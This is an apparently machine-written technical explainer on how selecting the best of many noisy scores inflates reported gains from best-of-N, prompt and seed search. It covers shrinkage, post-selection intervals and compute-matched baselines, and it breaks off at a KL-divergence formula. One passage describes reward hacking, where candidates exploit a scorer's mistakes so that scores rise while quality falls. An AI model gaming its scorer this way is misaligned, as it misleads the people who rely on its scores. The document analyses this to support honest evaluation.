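# How much of the reported gain from search-based alignment methods is selection on noisy scores

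## Why the best of many noisy scores is too high

Search-based alignment methods bring an AI system's behaviour closer to what people want by generating many candidates, scoring each one and keeping the best. Most of them leave the model's weights unchanged and instead vary the response, the random starting point, the prompt, a program, or the set-up in which an agent works. The scorer can be a reward model (a network that predicts which responses people prefer), a second language model acting as a judge, a verifier that checks answers, or accuracy on a set of test items.

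Suppose a shop's chat assistant has to refuse a refund without offending the customer. It drafts 16 replies, a reward model scores them, and the customer sees only the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-N with N = 16. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is to draw N candidates from the unmodified model and return one with the maximum score, breaking ties at random.

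Seed search applies the same idea to the random input that starts a generation. An image generator produces a different picture of "three red apples on a blue plate" for every seed, so a designer can run 16 seeds and keep the picture that scores highest on an automatic measure of how closely it matches the request. Prompt search varies the standing instruction. The shop writes 16 versions of the text that precedes every customer message, tries each version on the same 100 past messages, and deploys the one that handles the most messages correctly. Selecting a refund reply or an apple picture is meant to improve alignment, or how well the output fits what people want. The prompt search improves task accuracy. The same statistics apply to both, but a gain in one is not evidence of a gain in the other.

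The winner's selection score, meaning its score on the evidence used to choose it, is usually too high, even though it is the obvious number to report. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. The winner's held-out score avoids this bias because it is measured on evidence that played no part in the choice.

### Unbiased scores and a biased winner

Write each candidate's score as a sum:

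score = true quality + error

A candidate's true quality is the score it would get from a flawless scorer with unlimited evidence. A score is unbiased if its error averages zero for any candidate chosen before scoring. Even when every score is unbiased, the winner's score is too high on average, which most people don't expect.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on business decisions, gives the standard illustration. In it, three options are each worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates the value of each with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85 because it tends to be one with a positive error. An analyst who always takes the option with the highest estimate therefore overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

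A short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) shows that the result does not depend on normal errors or equal options. The picked option, which has the highest estimate, is worth no more than the best option, which has the highest true value. The picked option's estimate is also at least as high as the best option's. The picked option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best option is. Which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so the best option's overestimate averages zero, and the picked option's averages zero or more.

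Real differences between the options reduce the overestimate, but slowly. If the three true values lie one standard deviation of the noise apart, the analyst picks the right option 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The original article gave the overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, and those numbers still appear in teaching material.

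Shared errors also shrink the bias. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option looks too good on average. If the errors always move together, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, and the bias vanishes. Prompt search has shared errors because every candidate is scored on the same test items, so an easy batch raises all the scores without changing their ranking.

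### How far the winner stands above the average

With normal scores, the winner's average lead depends on the number of candidates, N, only through the expected maximum, which is the average of the highest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The expected maximum has no simple exact formula for general N, so people look it up. The second column below comes from a table of numerically integrated values on the web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

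| Candidates (N) | Expected maximum | √(2 ln N) | Excess of the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 62% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 33% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |

The third column, √(2 ln N), is a shortcut common in machine-learning papers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states that it is an upper bound on the expected maximum and that the gap between the two closes as N goes to infinity. The gap is wide at the values of N that searches use, so anyone who treats the shortcut as an estimate will attribute too much of a reported gain to luck.

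*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a study of search over the software that surrounds an agent, proves that the highest of K noisy scores exceeds that candidate's true mean by at most s√(2 ln K) on average, where s measures the size of the noise. The study's 48-task score has a standard deviation of 0.023 for a single run, so the bound for four candidates run once each is 0.038. This is a valid upper limit, but the best of four equally good candidates with normal noise would exceed its true mean by about 0.024 on average.

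The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 16 candidates to 100 takes about six times as many evaluations and raises the expected maximum by about 0.74 standard deviations.

### How much of the lead is real

Suppose now that candidates differ in true quality, with standard deviation T, and that the errors are independent of quality, with standard deviation E. Scores then have a standard deviation of √(T² + E²), and the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is

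lead = √(T² + E²) × expected maximum of N

To split this lead into skill and luck, one needs the reliability of the scores, the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality:

reliability = T² / (T² + E²)

For normal distributions, reliability is also the slope of the line that predicts quality from score. A candidate that scores ten points above the average is, on expectation, better than the average by ten points times the reliability. The search looks only at scores, so the fact that a candidate won carries no information about its quality beyond what its score already carries. The same slope therefore applies to the winner:

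real part = reliability × lead

inflated part = (1 − reliability) × lead

Animal breeders have used this formula, called the breeder's equation, for decades to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage will appear in its offspring. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives it for language models that rewrite their own instructions. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) reaches an equivalent formula for best-of-N sampling and for choosing among models.

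The shop's 16 prompt versions handle about 80% of messages correctly, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 100 test messages, the sampling error of each measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. If those errors are independent, the scores have a standard deviation of √(4 + 16) = 4.47 points. The best of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is 4.47 × 1.77 = 7.9 points. The reliability, or the share of score variance that comes from true differences, is 4/20 = 0.2, so about 1.6 of the 7.9 points are real and 6.3 are luck. The shop therefore sees accuracy rise from 80% to almost 88%, when the chosen version's expected accuracy for customers is a little under 82%.

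These figures are averages over many such searches. In any one search, the winning prompt's true accuracy can be somewhat higher or lower, and in about one search in five it is below the average true accuracy of the 16 prompts.

Testing more versions does not increase the share of the winner's lead that is real. With 100 versions instead of 16, the lead rises to 11.2 points, of which 2.2 are real. Testing each version on more messages does increase that share. With 16 versions and 1,600 messages per version, the error falls to 1 point and reliability rises to 0.8. The winner then leads by only 3.9 points, about half its lead in the original 16-version test, but 3.2 of those points are real, about twice as many as before.

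The calculation so far assumed that each version's noise is independent, which overstates the luck when all versions are scored on the same test set. Hu and Tang found that 44 to 60% of the noise variance in a rewritten instruction's apparent gain was specific to that rewrite, and the rest was shared with the other rewrites in the batch. If half the noise variance in the shop's example is common to all versions, the lead drops to 6.1 points, of which 2.0 are real and 4.1, or two thirds of the lead, are luck.

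A search that tests one candidate at a time can produce the same effect if it keeps a change only when the change scores better. Hu and Tang work out the case of a change that is truly harmful by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. Measurements of such changes are right on average, but for the changes the search keeps, they are too favourable by an average of 1.53 standard deviations. If the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 4 points, each kept change lowers the true score by 4 points but appears, on average, to raise it by about 2.

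Public leaderboards offer a check on this simple model, since calling the top entry the state of the art also means choosing the highest noisy score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, when it had 173 entries and two leaders tied at 79.2% task accuracy. If all 173 entries were equally good and had independent errors, the formula would put the leaders' inflation near 5 points. Xu and colleagues estimated it at 0.9 points by resampling the tasks, presumably because few entries were ever in contention and because entries that face the same tasks share part of their luck. The equal-quality formula is a worst case. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves more generally that, for models on one validation set, real differences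 between them can only reduce the selection bias. Even 0.9 points was enough to matter, because the top score rose 13 times in 2025 and 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation.

The model can also overestimate the winner's quality. It assumes that errors are equally large for good and bad candidates. Under that assumption, the winner is always better than a random draw, if only slightly. *Whether or Where?* (2026) drops the assumption. If the size of the scorer's error depends on true quality, the winner's quality converges on whatever level has the largest errors as N grows. If that level is below average, a large enough search does worse than picking at random. This is one way reward hacking can arise, in which scores rise because candidates exploit the scorer's mistakes.

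### Four causes of an overstated gain

The terms "inflation" and "overstatement" follow Hu and Tang. Inflation is a candidate's selection score minus its held-out score. Overstatement is the gain on the selection evidence minus the gain on held-out evidence. Suppose the shop's old prompt scores 80 on the test messages and 79 on new ones, while the winner scores 90 and 84. The winner's inflation is 6 points. The reported gain is 10 points and the held-out gain is 5, so the overstatement is 5 points. This is one point less than the winner's inflation because the old prompt's score was also inflated by one point.

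Sampling noise, systematic scorer error and reuse of the same items can each lead to an overstated gain. Unequal compute can make a method look good even when the held-out gain is real, and these problems need different remedies.

**Sampling noise** is chance variation in which items are in the test set, how the model answers them on a given run, and how a judge that varies from call to call rates the answers. The remedy is to rescore the winner on fresh draws of whatever was random. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* separates the two main sources, runs and tasks. Repeated runs on its 48 selection tasks average out the variation between runs, but only its 72 held-out tasks can be used to test whether a gain carries over to other work. Xu and colleagues used a similar split on 14 benchmarks, ranking entries on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half, 200 times per benchmark.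 The top entry's score was off by 2.38 points on average. When no fresh items are available, the fallback is shrinkage, which pulls the winner's estimate towards the group average in proportion to its unreliability.

**Systematic scorer error** persists when the measurement is repeated. For example, a reward model may give higher scores to longer replies. Rescoring the same output with the same deterministic scorer returns the same number, so it does not remove this error. New test messages do not help much either if the winning prompt also produces long replies to them.

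Arbuzov's version of the score model splits the error into fresh noise and a lasting bias, part of which is shared among judges and part of which is specific to each judge. Bias can change the winner only if it favors some candidates over others, and averaging over judges removes only the part they do not share. In Arbuzov's calculation for a leaderboard of 20 equally good models, one judge overstates the winner by 2.09 on a log-odds scale. Ten judges with unrelated biases reduce this to 0.66. Ten judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduce it only to 1.07, and adding more such judges cannot bring it below 0.89. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, similarly warn that less correlated judges reduce the part of the overstatement that comes from variance but do not by themselves deal with unobserved bias.

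The remedy is to rescore the winner with an independent scorer, whose errors are unrelated to those of the scorer used for selection. Human raters are the usual choice. The second scorer need not be more accurate than the first, because its errors did not affect which candidate won and so do not favour the winner on average.

**Reuse of the same items** can inflate the score further with each round. A search that improves a prompt step by step often tests every new version on the same small set. By the second round, part of the current version's score already comes from luck on those items, and later winners can add more. In Hu and Tang's experiments with repeated rewriting, which measure task accuracy, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the loop reused 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The single-round formula no longer applies, because it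 assumes a fresh set of items. Shrinkage does not fix this because, as Hu and Tang conclude, a loop's own records cannot reveal the accumulated inflation. Testing on items that no round has used does reveal it, but if researchers check those items after every round and stop when the score is good, the items have become part of the selection.

Correcting for **unequal compute** requires a compute-matched baseline, which is a simpler method with the same budget of samples, tokens, evaluations or money as the method under test. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents come up with scientific ideas, a closed-loop method scored 0.245 higher than a single run of a plain agent, but it used about 21 model calls and the plain agent used about 7. The best of three plain runs, which together used about 21 calls, scored 0.79 higher than a single run. At equal compute, the closed-loop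 method was significantly worse than the plain agent with three of the four underlying models, and the two tied with the fourth model.

But that comparison is also subject to the winner's curse. The scorer that picked the best of the three plain runs also graded it, so some of the 0.79 may be luck, and *AgentIdeaBench* treats the figure as an upper limit on what the extra compute can achieve. The result is good evidence against crediting the method's design with the 0.245, but much weaker evidence for deploying best-of-3.

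Giving two methods the same nominal budget does not guarantee equal running time. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compared three systems that build machine-learning models automatically within a time limit. Two treated the limit as a hard stop, but the third checked it only as a condition for continuing its main loop. The baseline must also be allowed to keep its best score from the same budget. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026), each search policy gets a budget worth five full runs, so the baseline's score is the maximum of five baseline runs. Comparing the baseline with itself under the same procedure gave nearly even win rates, as a fair comparison should when there is no difference to find.

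### Searches for every request and searches run once

The right choice among these remedies depends on how the winner is used. In the refund example, the search runs again for every customer, and the winning reply is itself the product. A reply that came out well by chance is still a good reply, so the score model counts that luck as part of true quality and only the scorer's mistakes as error. Judging that one reply therefore calls for an independent scorer rather than fresh test items.

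Such a search also has to be repeated for every request. Sixteen drafts take roughly sixteen times as much compute as one, so a rival method should get the same compute per request. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) applied that standard to Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which a model criticises its own answer and tries again. With equal token budgets, both did worse than plain repeated sampling in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

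The shop's prompt search runs once, and its winner then serves thousands of new messages. Luck on the 100 test messages doesn't carry over to new ones, so a held-out score is essential. The search uses 1,600 evaluations (16 versions on 100 messages each), and the winning prompt then takes about as much compute per message as any other prompt of its length. The matched baseline is a simpler search, such as random rewording, with the same 1,600 evaluations. Comparing the compute used by prompt search and best-of-16 requires a guess about traffic, because best-of-16 adds 15 drafts to every request. By the 107th request, those extra drafts have used more model calls than the whole prompt search.

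A seed can be chosen for one request or for reuse. A designer who picks the best of 16 pictures and throws the other seeds away has searched for one request. If the designer notices that one seed tends to give good pictures and uses it for all later work, the seed has the same role as a prompt, and only its results on new requests can show whether it is better than the others.

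## Business decisions and online experiments: correcting the winner's estimate

Decision analysts and companies that run online experiments studied the winner's curse well before AI researchers did, because they choose among options using noisy estimates and later find out what the chosen option was worth. They developed ways to correct the winner's estimate and to calculate a margin of error that remains valid after selection. Most of these methods assume that each estimate is right on average before selection, as in a randomised experiment, but scores from a reward model or a language-model judge often aren't.

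### Disappointing projects and product launches

The corrected figures from Smith and Winkler fall much more slowly than the original ones as the three options in their simulation move further apart. The table gives gaps and overestimates in standard deviations of the noise.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Average overestimate, 2006 | Average overestimate, corrected |
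|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 66% | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 1.4 | 83% | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| 2.4 | 95% | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

A gap of 0.4 barely reduces the overestimate, which is 0.85 when the three options are identical. At a gap of 2.4, the analyst almost always chooses correctly but still slightly overestimates the chosen option's value.

The statistician Andrew Gelman published on the same problem in 2007 with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, independently of Smith and Winkler. He stresses that the curse affects the estimate, not the decision. It is sensible to take the better-looking option at every fork in a decision tree, but it is a mistake to treat the sum of those options' estimated payoffs as the value of the tree.

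Online companies make a similar mistake when they add up the results of A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company shows a changed product to some randomly chosen users and the current product to the rest, then compares the two groups. It usually launches only the changes with clearly positive results, so the sum of their measured effects is too high. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, estimate this bias for the total effect of product changes. If a change has true effect a and standard error s, and the company launches it when its measured effect exceeds c, then with normal errors the change adds to the total an average overestimate of

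bias = s × φ((c − a)/s)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The bias is largest for changes whose true effect is right at the threshold.

Suppose a company tests 100 changes that all do nothing and launches any that score above 1.96 standard errors. On average, it will launch two or three, with a combined measured effect of 5.8 standard errors, all of it bias. The formula gives this bias exactly, but only if the company knows the true effects. If it uses the measured effects instead, the estimated bias averages 10.8 standard errors, nearly twice the true bias. For changes whose true effect is exactly at the threshold, the same substitution underestimates the bias by about 30%.

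*Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, warns that inflated totals can also distort how a company divides resources among its product groups. It proposes shrinking each measured effect before computing the total.

### Shrinking the winner's score

Smith and Winkler also proposed a Bayesian remedy. Before seeing any estimates, the analyst states how the true values are likely to be spread. The analyst then uses that to adjust each estimate and ranks the options by the adjusted values.

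With normal distributions, the adjustment takes a few lines to derive. Let true quality q have mean m and standard deviation T across candidates, and let a score x equal q plus an error with standard deviation E. Before scoring, the plausibility of a given q is proportional to exp(−(q − m)²/2T²). Observing x multiplies this by exp(−(x − q)²/2E²). The product is another normal curve, with its peak where

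(q − m)/T² = (x − q)/E²

Solving for q gives the shrinkage estimate:

estimate = m + T²/(T² + E²) × (x − m)

The fraction is the reliability, so the estimate is the group mean plus the reliability times the candidate's lead.

For the average winner of the shop's 16-prompt search, the estimate is 80 + 0.2 × 7.9, or 81.6%. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of E times the square root of the reliability, or 1.8 points, which gives a 95% range of about 78% to 85%. If m, T and E are right, the estimate needs no further correction for having picked the highest score.

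The shop does not know m and T, but it can estimate them from the 16 scores, an approach called empirical Bayes. It estimates m with the average score, and T² with the variance of the scores minus the noise variance. In the example, the estimate of T² is 20 − 16 = 4.

Companies with many past experiments can also find the reliability by splitting each experiment's users at random into two halves and fitting a line that predicts the second half's result from the first half's. The slope is the reliability of a half-size experiment. *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies regression and empirical Bayes corrections. With prompts, if the slope between halves of the test set is r, the reliability of the full set is 2r/(1 + r). The shop would expect a slope of 0.11 from halves of 50 messages, which again gives a reliability of 0.2 for all 100.

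### Tweedie's formula

The shrinkage estimate assumes a normal spread of true quality. Tweedie's formula drops that assumption and keeps only the normal noise:

estimate = x + E² × (slope of log f at x)

Here f is the density of the observed scores, a smooth curve that shows how common each score is. It is the average of the noise distribution over all possible true qualities. Differentiating the noise distribution multiplies it by −(x − q)/E², so the slope of log f equals −(x − average q given x)/E². Rearranging gives the formula.

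In the shop's normal example, the slope of log f at 87.9 is −7.9/20, or −0.395. Multiplying this by the noise variance of 16 gives −6.3, and adding that to 87.9 gives 81.6%, the same estimate as before. If scores thin out more slowly at the top than they do under a normal curve, the slope is less steep and the correction to the winner's score is smaller.

*Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (Efron, 2011) examines the formula as a correction for selection bias when there are many estimates, and traces its first appearance to a 1956 paper by Herbert Robbins. The formula is appealing because it works without knowing the true distribution of quality. Geneticists use it in studies that test huge numbers of genetic variants at once. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a procedure in which they sort the scores, divide their range into bins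 of equal width, and use the bins to estimate log f and its slope.

A search over 16 prompts produces too few scores for this correction, which depends on the slope at the winner's score. That score is at the edge of the data, with no scores beyond it. The correction is better suited to a search with thousands of candidates, provided the researchers know the size of the noise.

### When shrinkage changes the choice

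If every candidate's score is equally noisy, shrinkage moves each score the same fraction of the way towards a common mean. The order stays the same, so the same candidate is deployed and only its reported score changes.

When some scores are noisier than others, the corrected estimates can favor a different candidate than the raw scores do. Suppose the shop tests prompt A on 100 messages and prompt B on 400, and they score 88% and 85%. A's score has a noise standard deviation of 4 points and a reliability of 0.2, so its corrected estimate is 81.6%. B's score has a noise standard deviation of 2 points and a reliability of 0.5, so its corrected estimate is 82.5%, and the shop should deploy B. Noise is unequal in this way whenever a search saves money by testing some candidates less than others.

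*Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose among options with noisy scores when the noise is normal and of known size but the distribution of true rewards is unknown. It proves that picking the highest raw score can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best possible rule, and that this is still true if a fixed multiple of the noise level is first subtracted from each score. A simple threshold rule does better, securing a constant fraction of what someone who knew the true values would get, as long as not too many options are extremely noisy.

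### Intervals for a selected winner

The shop also needs an interval around the corrected estimate to judge how wrong it might be. The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, contains the true value less than 95% of the time for a selected winner.

In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) ran simulations based on JOBSTART, a randomised trial of job training for American school dropouts at 13 sites. In these simulations, the usual estimate for the site with the largest estimated effect was too high about 85% of the time, and the usual 95% interval covered that site's true effect only about 80% of the time.

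The conditional method accounts for the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. Suppose the shop's best prompt scores 88%, the runner-up scores 86%, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 4 points.

1. Given that the best prompt won, its score had to be above 86. Its distribution is therefore a normal curve cut off at 86.
2. For each possible true accuracy, the shop calculates how often a draw from that cut-off curve would exceed 88.
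3. The true accuracy for which the answer is 50% becomes the corrected estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. Here it is 83.7%.
4. The true accuracies for which the answers are 2.5% and 97.5% become the ends of the interval. Here they are 58% and 95%.

The interval is so wide because a prompt that beats a close rival by two points could be a mediocre prompt that scored well by chance, and the cut-off curve looks almost the same for a mediocre prompt as for a terrible one. The corrected estimate is also higher than the 81.6% that shrinkage gives for a score of 88, because the conditional method assumes nothing about how the prompts' true accuracies are spread.

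To limit the width, Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method. It first gives every candidate an interval, wide enough that all the intervals are very likely to contain their true values at once, and then applies the conditional calculation only within the winner's interval. With 16 candidates and the common choice of assigning a tenth of the allowed error to the first step, the shop's hybrid interval runs from about 74% to 95%.

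In the actual JOBSTART data, these corrections changed little. The San Jose site had raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while a later replication of its programme at 12 other sites found an effect of −$1,135. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse alone cannot explain the difference. A disappointing replication is therefore weak evidence of the curse unless the original lead was small compared with its noise.

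Their other example shows a larger correction. In 50 American urban areas, they picked the neighbourhoods that seemed best for children's later incomes. The average estimated benefit was 12.25 percentile points of adult income with the usual method, 10.27 with the hybrid and 8.19 with the conditional method. The intervals averaged 1.13, 3.58 and 21.46 points wide, respectively.

#### The zoom correction

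The conditional and hybrid methods need approximately normal errors and an estimate of how the candidates' errors are related. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a method that works however the errors are related. This suits prompt search, where every version is tested on the same messages.

The starting point is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error equally among all the candidates and widens every interval accordingly. With 16 candidates, each interval extends 2.96 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. This is safe but wasteful if some candidates had no realistic chance of winning. The zoom correction removes them from the calculation. In the simple version, the lower end of the winner's interval comes from these steps:

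1. Calculate how far each candidate's score is behind the winner's, and start with the candidate furthest behind.
2. Calculate the Bonferroni margin for the candidates that remain.
3. If the weakest remaining candidate is within four margins of the winner, stop and use that margin.
4. Otherwise drop that candidate, deduct a small charge from the error allowance to cover the chance that dropping it was wrong, and return to step 2.

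The upper end of the interval uses the same procedure, but with a limit of two margins and a slightly different adjustment. If every other option scores far below the winner, the interval narrows to the usual one.

Suppose the shop tests each of 16 prompts on 1,600 messages, with noise of about 1 point. If 12 prompts are broken and score more than 20 points below the winner, the method drops them with almost no penalty. The margin falls from 2.96 points to 2.5, the Bonferroni margin for the four remaining candidates.

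However, the zoom correction does not help in the original test with 100 messages each. The margin is 11.8 points, and 16 scores from that search typically span only about 16 points, so no candidate is far enough behind to drop. A winner at 88% therefore has the Bonferroni interval, 76% to nearly 100%.

Zrnic and Fithian tried the zoom correction on AI leaderboards with an error rate of 10%. Chatbot Arena measures human preference, not task accuracy, by having users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Bonferroni left nine models there that might have the highest true win rate, and the zoom correction left six. On the ImageNet benchmark for image classifiers, both methods left the same three models when accuracy counted only each classifier's top guess.

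#### What the 95% refers to

Hybrid and zoom intervals contain the winner's true value in 95% of repetitions of the whole search, counting all repetitions together regardless of which candidate wins. Of the three methods, only the conditional one also guarantees 95% coverage among just the repetitions in which a particular candidate, such as prompt 7, wins.

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues showed in a simulation that zoom intervals can fail to meet this stricter standard (*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, 2026). Their alternative adds a little randomness to the choice, so a high scorer is very likely to win, but not necessarily the top one. Its choices were nearly as good as taking the top scorer, and the standard conditional intervals were almost six times as long as theirs. The stricter guarantee matters when a claim is about one particular drug or prompt, but coverage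 over whole searches is enough for a claim about what a search method usually delivers.

### The winner's value, its gain and the regret

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, argue that the right correction depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. They distinguish the following quantities:

- The selective curse is the winner's score minus the winner's true value.
- The global curse is the winner's score minus the true value of the best candidate.
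- Regret is the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the winner.

The selective curse minus the global curse always equals the regret. If the shop's winner scores 88% but has a true score of 82%, and the best of the 16 prompts has a true score of 84%, the selective curse is 6 points (88 − 82), the global curse is 4 (88 − 84) and the regret is 2 (84 − 82).

A shop that already has a working prompt usually cares most about the gain over it. The selective curse is the more relevant bias for this question, because the gain from switching depends on the true value of the prompt the shop deploys. Berman and colleagues instead link the question to the global curse. If the old prompt took no part in the selection, the measured gain is too high on average by the same amount as the winner's score, and the old prompt's measurement error adds to the uncertainty. Most corrections also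 make the estimate more variable, and Berman and colleagues warn that this can leave a company unable to say with confidence whether a better option is worth launching.

Minimizing regret requires no correction when all options are measured with equal noise, and splitting the data increases regret. If two prompts are truly 4 points apart and each is measured with a noise of 4 points, picking the higher score chooses the worse prompt 24% of the time, for an average regret of 0.96 points. If the shop sets aside half its messages for an unbiased estimate, it chooses the worse prompt 31% of the time and the average regret rises to 1.23 points. In the JOBSTART simulations of Andrews and colleagues, choosing a site with half the data cut the average true effect of the chosen site by more than 25%.

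If new messages are easy to collect, the shop can avoid the loss by using all 100 messages to choose a prompt, then testing only the winner and the old prompt on new ones.

Berman and colleagues compared corrections in simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 participants. The plain estimate did best on nearly every measure when the options' true means differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes. When the means were equal or close, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's own value. In cross-fitting, the analyst picks a winner using one half of the data and measures it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. The two halves can produce different winners, so the average describes the selection procedure better than it describes any one candidate.

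The 0.8 threshold does not transfer directly to AI tests. For prompts that handle about 80% of messages correctly, it would mean a difference of 32 percentage points. The bias depends on the size of the true gaps between candidates relative to the noise in each candidate's score. As a rough guide from the corrected Smith and Winkler figures, the bias is small once true gaps reach about three standard deviations of that noise.

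Berman and colleagues calibrated a simulation to the A/B testing platform Optimizely, with 5,700 visitors and two to ten versions per test, where 82% of the versions had no effect. Correcting the winner's estimate was worthwhile whenever the goal was to estimate value. Cross-fitting generally had the least bias, and shrinkage had the lowest average squared error when there were few versions. The uncorrected estimate had the lowest regret throughout.

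### Where shrinkage goes wrong

The shrunken total in *Overcoming the winner's curse* is unbiased only if the company's **prior** correctly describes the spread of true effects. In the neighbourhood study, Andrews and colleagues found that the true effects did not fit a normal distribution well. Empirical Bayes intervals based on a normal prior contained the true effect from 1% to just over 80% of the time, depending on the urban area.

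Heavy tails are a common way for the normal assumption to fail. Suppose 1 prompt in 20 is a breakthrough, about 9 points better than the rest, which are all equally good. The mean and standard deviation of true accuracy can still be 80 and 2, so the normal formula gives the same estimates as before. It corrects too much for a prompt that scores 92%, which is likely a breakthrough, estimating 82.4% when the correct expected accuracy is 87.1%. It corrects too little for a prompt that scores 85%, which is probably an ordinary prompt that was lucky, estimating 81.0% when the correct figure is 80.3%.

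The spread of true quality is hard to estimate with few candidates. In the shop's example, the sample variance of 16 scores averages 20 but has a standard deviation of about 7. In roughly a third of such searches, the sample variance falls below the noise variance of 16, so the estimated reliability is zero and the formula treats the winner's entire lead as luck. A sample variance one standard deviation too high gives a reliability of about 0.4, twice the true value. Berman and colleagues raise the same problem and add that shrinkage can underrate an option that really is far better than the others.

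Candidates may also come from groups with different averages. If a lawyer writes four of the prompts and a program produces the other 12 by rewording the old prompt, pulling all 16 scores towards one average may distort the scores of the lawyer's prompts. Zhao, Lee and Barnes (2010), in *On Application of the Empirical Bayes Shrinkage in Epidemiological Settings*, warn that shrinkage can give erratic and misleading results when group averages differ significantly. Shrinking each prompt's score towards the average for its own source would be safer, though an average of only four scores would be imprecise.

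**Errors shared by all candidates** cause two problems. First, if the test messages happen to be easy and raise every score by 3 points, the group mean and the shrunken estimate also rise by 3 points. Comparing the winner with the old prompt on the same messages removes this error. Second, shared errors can make the formula shrink the scores too much. If half of the shop's noise variance is shared, the variance between scores is only 4 + 8 = 12. Subtracting the full noise variance of 16 gives a negative number, which the formula treats as zero reliability. The correct reliability for comparing the prompts is 4/12, or one third.

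**Systematic scorer bias** is the most serious limit for AI searches, since shrinkage counts it as quality. Suppose the shop uses a language-model judge that gives longer replies higher scores, which adds differences between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points. The true differences still have a standard deviation of 2 and the noise one of 4, so the scores have a variance of 4 + 9 + 16 = 29. After subtracting the noise, the shop concludes that 13/29, or 45%, of the winner's lead is real. The true share is 4/29, or 14%. More test messages make the overestimate larger. If they cut the noise to 1 point, the shop would count 93% of the lead as real when the true share is 29%.

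Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large such an error can become even when researchers split their data. They studied the practice of using a prediction model to choose each person's treatment and then using predictions again to estimate the benefit. Of 55 papers they found in *Management Science*, 53 relied on this practice.

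To test this, researchers simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment rule could raise employment above the level from random placement. The standard evaluation still showed gains of around 60%, within the 22 to 75% range that published studies had reported from real refugee data. Training separate models for choosing assignments and evaluating them does not solve the problem, because two models of the same type can make the same mistakes about the same people, and the evaluation then misses those mistakes.

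Bastani and colleagues exempt ordinary A/B tests from their criticism, because these tests give each version to a random group and measure real outcomes. A search guided by a reward model is closer to the refugee case, because the reward model predicts people's preferences instead of recording them. After seeing the criticism, one of the refugee research teams established real gains using new estimates that do not depend on predicted outcomes. The equivalent for a reward-model search is to have people rate the chosen replies.

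## Best-of-N responses chosen by a reward model

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, ask people to choose between them, and adjust the model until its scores match the choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

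If the model gives reply A a score of 1.2 and reply B a score of 0.2, the predicted chance that people choose A is 73%. The training loss for the pair is the negative natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual choice, so the loss is 0.31 if people chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every reply to one prompt changes nothing. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of other replies to the same prompt. In one example from *From Curiosity to Caution*, a score of 0.15 was the highest among 1,000 replies to a maths problem, while a score of 0.31 ranked 976th among the replies to another.

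Best-of-N needs only the ranking within a prompt, because it compares the shop's N drafts for one customer message only with each other.

### How far selection moves the output

The usual measure of how strongly best-of-N selects is the KL divergence between its replies and those of the unmodified model. This is the average, over the replies that best-of-N returns, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection made each reply. It has a simple formula:

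KL divergence ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

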